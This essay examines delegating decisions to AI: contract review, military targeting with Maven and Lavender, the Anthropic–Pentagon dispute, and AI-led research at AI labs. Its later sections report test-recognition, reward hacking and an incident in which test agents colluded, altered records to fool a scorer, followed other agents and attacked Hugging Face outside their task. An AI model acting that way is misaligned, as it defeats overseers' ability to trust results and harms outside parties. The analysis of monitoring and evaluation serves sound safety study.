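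**The law requires an official's own reasons, though the official need not write every word.** In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence, but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. An official can probably use a model in much the same way, but is at fault if they sign reasons they have not considered. Better models may make this more likely, because a draft with no obvious mistakes gives a busy official less reason to stop and think. Courts also rarely question officials about how they reached a decision, so a signature given without thought can easily go undetected.

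These faults can occur separately. Checking whether a contract's price is reasonable may not involve contested values, but it depends on market prices that the contract doesn't contain. A judge's order rests largely on facts in the record and can be corrected on appeal, but the parties are still owed the judge's own reasons.

### Finding the passage

Some of the work of reviewing the same contracts suits a language model. A model could find the passages that describe what the vendor does, who uses the service and when the agreement ends, and quote them with page numbers. It could then route each file to the hospital and contracting officer responsible. A reviewer could check each quotation against the page in seconds, and an office that received a file by mistake could forward it. For the ceiling lifts, a search of the whole contract could have found the sentence describing them as "critical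 safety devices". Someone at the hospital could then have said whether its own staff could maintain them.

The VA's inspector general already uses AI for similar work. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the office has used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from its inspections. How well the tool suits this work depends on what inspectors ask it to do. They can check a quotation it supplies against the transcript, but asking it to judge whether a hospital is safe would repeat most of the faults of the contract tool.

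Even in a search, a missing passage is harder to notice than a wrong one. Staff would need to read a random sample of documents in full to see what the model missed. If they read 300 contracts and found no important omissions, they could be reasonably confident that the model missed something important in fewer than 1% of contracts. This follows from the same 3/*n* rule that applies to Utah's prescription renewals.

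## Military targeting: human approval under time pressure

Military staff may have only minutes to review a target and can't undo a strike, whereas officials at Veterans Affairs had hours to review hundreds of contracts and could reinstate one they had cancelled by mistake. Armies can now make a great many of these targeting decisions. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

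### From sensor to strike

The US military often divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Its main AI tool for this work is the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and software now contributes to most of the steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What Maven reportedly does |
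|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target | Scans satellite and drone images |
| Fix | Establish what it is and where | Supplies coordinates |
| Track | Follow it if it moves | Combines data from many sensors on one display |
| Target | Rank it, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, check the law, approve | Ranks targets and offers a commander options for striking them |
| Engage | Carry out the strike | Nothing, according to the Pentagon |
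| Assess | Find out what the strike did | Analyses the results |

In a demonstration posted online, a Pentagon official showed the Maven Smart System turning a detected threat into a set of options for a commander. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Pentagon also told Bloomberg that its AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

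Most of what is known about Maven's role in Iran comes from unnamed sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that cites people familiar with the programme. They said that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post and later declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Hundreds of proposals are far fewer than 13,000 strikes, and no official has said how many of the targets came from software.

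The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”*, a second-hand account of the Post's report, adds that Maven assesses the legal grounds for a strike before a person sees the option. The claim is important, but the source is weak. If it is correct, the same system supplies both the target and a legal argument for attacking it. A military lawyer who starts from that argument is a less independent check than one who starts from the evidence.

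### The school in Minab

The worst known harm to civilians in the war was a strike on an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. The Bulgarian site Money.bg, in *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, puts the death toll above 165, most of them schoolgirls. It also reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile probably hit the school.

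There is no public evidence that an AI system proposed the target or misread an image of it. The sources who described the preliminary findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images show that the school had been separate from the base since about 2017. Some commentators still quickly connected the strike to AI. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw it as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

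Old coordinates could mislead a human analyst as easily as they could mislead software. Software that compared every target with recent images might have caught the error. The case does show that someone needed to ask how old the information was, and that reviewers need enough time to do this.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had adopted its list after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

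One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the sources, the check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who were not militants. The officers' examples of such errors included civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Most of the people wrongly listed would presumably be men, so checking the target's sex would miss nearly all of these errors, and *d* in the review formula for benefit claims would be close to zero.

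The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Several of the officers gave the same specific account, but outsiders have had no access to the system or its records.

Judging by the reported numbers, a shortage of hours probably doesn't fully explain the 20 seconds spent on each target. Reviewing 60 targets at that pace takes 20 minutes, while an officer who spent a 12-hour shift on them could give each one 12 minutes. If the account is accurate, the army either gave its officers many other things to do or didn't expect them to look for errors.

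### Minutes per target

The time available for review is easy to calculate. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours a day and must approve *N* targets, the average time per target is

minutes per target = 60 × *R* × *H* / *N*

Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts have a combined 14,400 minutes, or about 14 minutes per target if they review 1,000 targets. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank cited by Newsmax. At 400 a day, the same reviewers would have 36 minutes per target.

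That assumes each target needs only one person's attention. If a lawyer must see every target and only one lawyer is on duty at any time, there are 1,440 minutes of lawyer time a day, or less than a minute and a half for each of 1,000 targets. Adding analysts does not help, because every target still has to go through the lawyer. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public, so the staffing in the table is hypothetical, except in the Lavender row. The last column is a rough estimate of what a competent person could do.

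| Time per target | Arrangement | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Lavender, as reported | One simple fact, such as the person's sex |
| 1.4 minutes | One lawyer, 1,000 targets a day | That the summary makes sense and the coordinates match the building it describes |
| 3.6 minutes | One lawyer, 400 targets a day | Also the dates of the images, and whether the site is on a list of protected places |
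| 14 minutes | 20 reviewers, 1,000 targets a day | Also recent images of the site and the buildings around it |
| 36 minutes | 20 reviewers, 400 targets a day | Also the estimate of civilian harm, and a question to the analyst |

None of these review times is long enough for the reviewer to watch a building for a day and see who goes in. Someone must have done that earlier, and the reviewer has to trust the result.

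The averages may understate the time available to review each target for the first day in Iran, because planners had prepared many targets in advance. One lawyer who reviewed 1,000 of them over 30 twelve-hour days would have had nearly 22 minutes for each. But the averages overstate the time if reviewers also reject targets. A staff that approves half the proposals must review 800 to strike 400 targets, which halves the time for each proposal.

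Maven's supporters often claim that it lets about 20 people do work that once took 2,000. The claim comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study compared a US Army corps that used Maven in exercises with the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At equal output, human time per target would fall by 99%. Much of the eliminated work was probably copying data between systems, which has little value in itself. But some of the 2,000 people would also have noticed problems while doing it, and counting only finished targets doesn't show how many. Probasco also described the corps' goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

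Some attacks have to be fast. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and hitting many launchers at once can prevent deadly retaliation. But a building doesn't move, so when staff approve a strike on one in 90 seconds, the time pressure usually comes from a schedule that their own commanders set and could relax.

According to former officials cited by O'Connor, the AI systems in Iran largely did what their designers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Maximizing targets could be a misaligned goal, like the one in the hypothetical SNAP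 example. The number of targets struck is easy to raise and report, but it may have little to do with winning the war.

### Who trusts the machine too much

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the AI's recommendation. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested when people do this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly tested the adviser seemed, and measured each participant's knowledge of AI.

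Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied on advice more when the task was harder or when they had heard that the adviser was highly competent.

Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people different levels of knowledge about AI, so something else about the moderately informed group might explain the result. The participants were also members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. Still, the finding suggests that a short course could take officers from being wary of AI to knowing just enough to trust it too much. An army could check for this by giving its reviewers practice files with planted errors before and after the course.

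During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, even though their operators had a lot of training and faced real stakes. On 23 March, the system mistakenly classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

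On 2 April another battery killed an American pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew readied the launchers on orders, without deciding to shoot, and the system then fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that operators had learned to trust the software, and that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system misidentified only one friendly sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms and nine real ones, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. Crews who had trained mostly against simulated attacks would have thought that most alarms were real.

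### Could AI make strikes more precise?

Human targeting has also killed many civilians by mistake. In 1999 American planners used the wrong location for a target and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul watched an aid worker's car for hours, decided he was a terrorist, and killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. Software could check each target against current maps, detect a playground, calculate which nearby buildings a blast would damage, or suggest a smaller bomb. It does not get tired or angry. A military that refused such help could be delegating too little and killing more civilians as a result.

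The White House relies on this argument in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which asserts that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but cites no evidence. The public figures on accuracy are few and old. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army corps that had tested Maven correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall to 30% in snow. The software has surely improved since then, but recognising a tank is much easier than knowing who is inside a house.

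A convincing test would compare similar strikes planned with and without AI, counting how often each group hit the intended target and how many civilians died. Before a war, researchers could ask teams to review old target files under realistic time limits, with and without the software, using files whose true outcomes investigators had already established. Files containing a school or an outdated address would show how many errors each team caught. During a war, independent investigators would need access to the strike sites, because an army that counts the dead from the air may record civilians as fighters.

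A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose that 4% of strikes hit the wrong target without AI and 2% do with it. If AI also lets an army raise its strikes from 100 a day to 400, wrong strikes double from four a day to eight. AI looks better if the extra strikes end the war sooner, or if the army would otherwise have hit 400 targets with less care. Supporters of AI targeting therefore need evidence about how many strikes it leads to as well as how accurate they are.

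The Pentagon may not be collecting that evidence consistently. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage. The division that helps staff apply those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

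### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). A 2023 update left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve them before development and again before use, but it does not ban such weapons.

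The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. This is partly reasonable, because a Patriot crew facing a missile can't deliberate for as long as a planner choosing a bridge to strike. But the directive sets no minimum time, number of reviewers or standard of evidence.

The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Maven is not a weapon, and a missile that strikes a target chosen by an operator does not meet the definition, even if the operator took 20 seconds to choose the target from a machine's list. The approval the directive depends on could therefore become a formality without anyone breaking the rule. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*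 that disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon has become a serious gap as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

Two changes in 2026 point towards less human involvement. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, Bloomberg found. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and envisages others in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. On 5 June President Trump issued NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It does not repeat the directive's phrase about human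 judgement.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit its use. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

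The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. This argument has some force, because voters cannot remove a software company as they can a president, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and said Anthropic's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

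On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The military kept using Claude in the campaign, according to press reports based on unnamed sources. One source told the Post that if Anthropic cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

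Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to punish this one. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already inside national security systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

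In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably take the case. NSPM-11 had already made the Pentagon's view general policy in June, before either ruling. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

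The restriction on autonomous weapons would have mattered less in Iran than the dispute suggests. Anthropic objected to weapons that kill without human approval, but not to Claude proposing targets for a person to approve, which is what the Post's sources described. Anthropic's limit, like the directive's definition, depends on the person actually deciding whether to approve.

### The talks in Geneva

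Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one government can block them. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

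The conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced systems might not join.

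A treaty on weapons that attack without human intervention might not cover systems like Maven or Lavender, in which a person approves each target. Many governments in the talks want to require meaningful human control. To affect a 20-second approval, such a rule would have to specify what the person must know, how much time they must have, and who checks afterwards whether they were right.

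## AI companies that let AI do their research: when the goals may be wrong

Anthropic won't supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but it lets the model lead about a quarter of the company's own research and development. That work includes writing code, running experiments and testing new models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, delegates much of the same work. A fault that AI agents introduce into a new model, or fail to report, can affect everyone who uses that model, rather than the one household affected by a wrong decision on a benefit claim.

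### How much of the research they delegate

Anthropic's figure comes from an index it published in September 2026, based on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with people (AL3 or above). None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

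Anthropic based this on ratings that its own models made from internal records such as Slack messages. The models may rate work done by other copies of themselves too highly. The records may also leave out a researcher's corrections, which would make Claude look more independent than it was. Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

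According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

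OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also says that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. That share is weak evidence that people are in control, because a decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. People also base their priorities partly on experiments that agents ran and analysed. The agents could therefore influence the company's direction without choosing it, and people could gradually lose influence without the loss being visible in any single decision.

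Companies may next hand over the review of AI's work to AI. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend 80% of their time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the same job takes 30% of the original time, and two-thirds of that is review. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to automate the review too.

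Outsiders can verify little of this. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

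### Why a clean sample can mislead

An institution can estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its work. This estimate is less reliable when the system has a misaligned goal, for two reasons.

The errors may all be in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 agents each measure some aspect of a new model's safety, and each result is off by about 10%, as often too high as too low. Most of the errors cancel out, and the average is off by only about 0.3%. Suppose a second group's results are each off by just 2%, but always in the new model's favour. Their average is then off by 2%. Anyone checking the results one at a time would prefer the second group, although its average is about six times further from the truth.

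The system may also behave well when it detects a test. Checking *n* cases and finding no errors normally puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate, as with Utah's prescription renewals. But suppose a system misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will fail only a share *p*(1 − *r*) of the tests, so the bound on its behaviour in ordinary work is

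*p* < 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

| Share of tests the system recognises | Upper bound on misbehaviour after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No bound |

The institution usually doesn't know *r*, so it doesn't know which row applies. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the system fails to recognise some of them. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a system has little reason to fake misbehaviour that would delay its release. Tests can therefore justify stopping a release even when they can't prove the system is safe.

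Researchers have measured how well models recognize tests and how that recognition affects their behavior. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and real interactions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

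In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. Across 26 sets of tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers altered the reasoning to remove this awareness, and rarer when they strengthened it. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

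The fall in misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4% probably reflects a mixture of real improvement and the model's awareness that it was being tested. If the trained model still misbehaved in 13% of ordinary cases and behaved perfectly in every test it recognised, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to score 0.4%. That is possible but seems less likely.

An institution can avoid part of the problem by auditing real work after it is done, since the system can't recognise a test that nobody has yet decided to run. This works only if the records are accurate and the sample includes the situations in which the system would misbehave. If a system misbehaves only when it finds a valuable password, auditors will find nothing wrong in 10,000 cases without one.

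### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, to prove the attack had worked. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

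Many of the agents had an impossible task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without carrying out the attacks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it, including altering the records of their own actions. The version OpenAI was using didn't make that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

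Early reports suggested that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers (Fortune, 2026). METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be looking mainly for information on the scorer, and about 30 for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test by means it didn't allow.

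The attack was more than a mistake, because agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a particular weakness, but the agents pursued a passing score, which is the kind of reward hacking that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded elaborate cheating.

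Trying to score well doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, and a few wrote that they were acting for the "collective". OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work separately. Agents also took on goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

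The agents were being tested, so the incident wasn't a straightforward failure of delegated research. But research agents also work towards goals that somebody has to measure, often on the same company's systems. An agent asked to raise a new model's score on a safety test could improve the model or exploit a flaw in the test, and a manager who saw only the score couldn't tell which it had done.

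### What people at OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI cleared the shared system, which also erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

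OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about this incident, so the next kind of misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert about unusual activity in its systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts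 is false.

A restriction on one model may slow a company less than it appears to. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, because the model might be capable of hacking. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to training and experiments on other models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

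### Why the companies delegate safety work too

A company that responds by keeping AI away from research on AI safety might be delegating too little. If agents help make models more capable faster while people do all the safety work without AI, safety research will fall behind. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and help build defences against dangerous agents.

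The volume of work is a stronger argument. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and automated monitors screened all their actions before they took effect. If people had spent ten seconds on each decision, they would have needed about 17,000 full-time staff. Ten seconds is half the time that the Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target.

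METR's investigation had the same difficulty. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the records averaged two million tokens, one person would have needed about 65 years to read them full-time. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, though they also think a human researcher with enough time would have made far fewer errors.

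Companies may also devote too little to this work. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% in research done by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. The higher share for AI-led research is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the company learned from that work.

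### When AI checks AI

Using AI to oversee AI looks circular. If an agent produces too much work for people to check without AI, they need some reason to trust the AI that checks it. They could test the checker, but if AI runs and grades those tests, the same doubt applies to the results. A goal that the models share could then affect the work, the checks and the test results.

METR faced this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, because the model had itself taken part, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. The model's analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but was not confident that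 it would have noticed one.

One reply is that a checker doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as its failures differ from those of the system it checks. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same actions, the figure stays at 10%. A company can make shared failures less likely by using a model from a different developer, or an older and weaker one that it understands better. Even so, models trained on similar text in similar ways may share some blind spots.

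People can also test a monitor by hiding known past incidents among ordinary records and counting how many it flags. The monitor might still recognise that it is being tested, but a real record should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario. Investigators can also ask the AI for evidence they can verify, such as the exact passage in which an agent says it knows an action is out of scope. METR tried to check its AI's work in this way, but found many passages hard to interpret without reading a great deal of the surrounding text.

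By Anthropic's figures, people see little of the process directly. In August its monitors blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. A second system examines agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 records a week, which further automated review narrows down to about 50 for people to read. The number blocked, like an override rate, doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the monitors allowed. If people also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged records a week and found nothing wrong in a year, they could estimate that no more than about 0.1% of unflagged records contain a problem they would recognise. With so many agents at work, that could still be a large number of problems.

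Some evidence doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, so the circularity is never complete. Anyone using the system could see the July outage, and Hugging Face detected an intrusion in its own servers. Institutions that rely on human staff face a milder version of the same problem, since auditors may share the assumptions of the people they audit. These institutions deal with it partly by bringing in outsiders. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators will still need AI to read most of the records, but they can choose a different model and publish findings the company dislikes, if their agreement allows it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says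 that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

### Did the agents have hidden aims?

A misaligned goal does not have to be lasting. Some researchers worry that an AI system could keep a hidden aim across many tasks, cooperate while people are watching, and act on the aim once it has the chance. Most of the evidence from the Hugging Face incident fits a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to pass a particular test. The incident can look like an early example of a lasting hidden aim because the agents worked together in secret and tampered with records.

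In every case METR saw where an agent's reasoning mentioned altering records, the purpose was to trick the automated scorer, not to mislead people. The agents made no apparent effort to hide their reasoning, even though anyone with the full record could read it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Behavior driven by a fixed aim would probably depend less on the setting, unless the model was hiding that aim in the settings that looked most closely watched.

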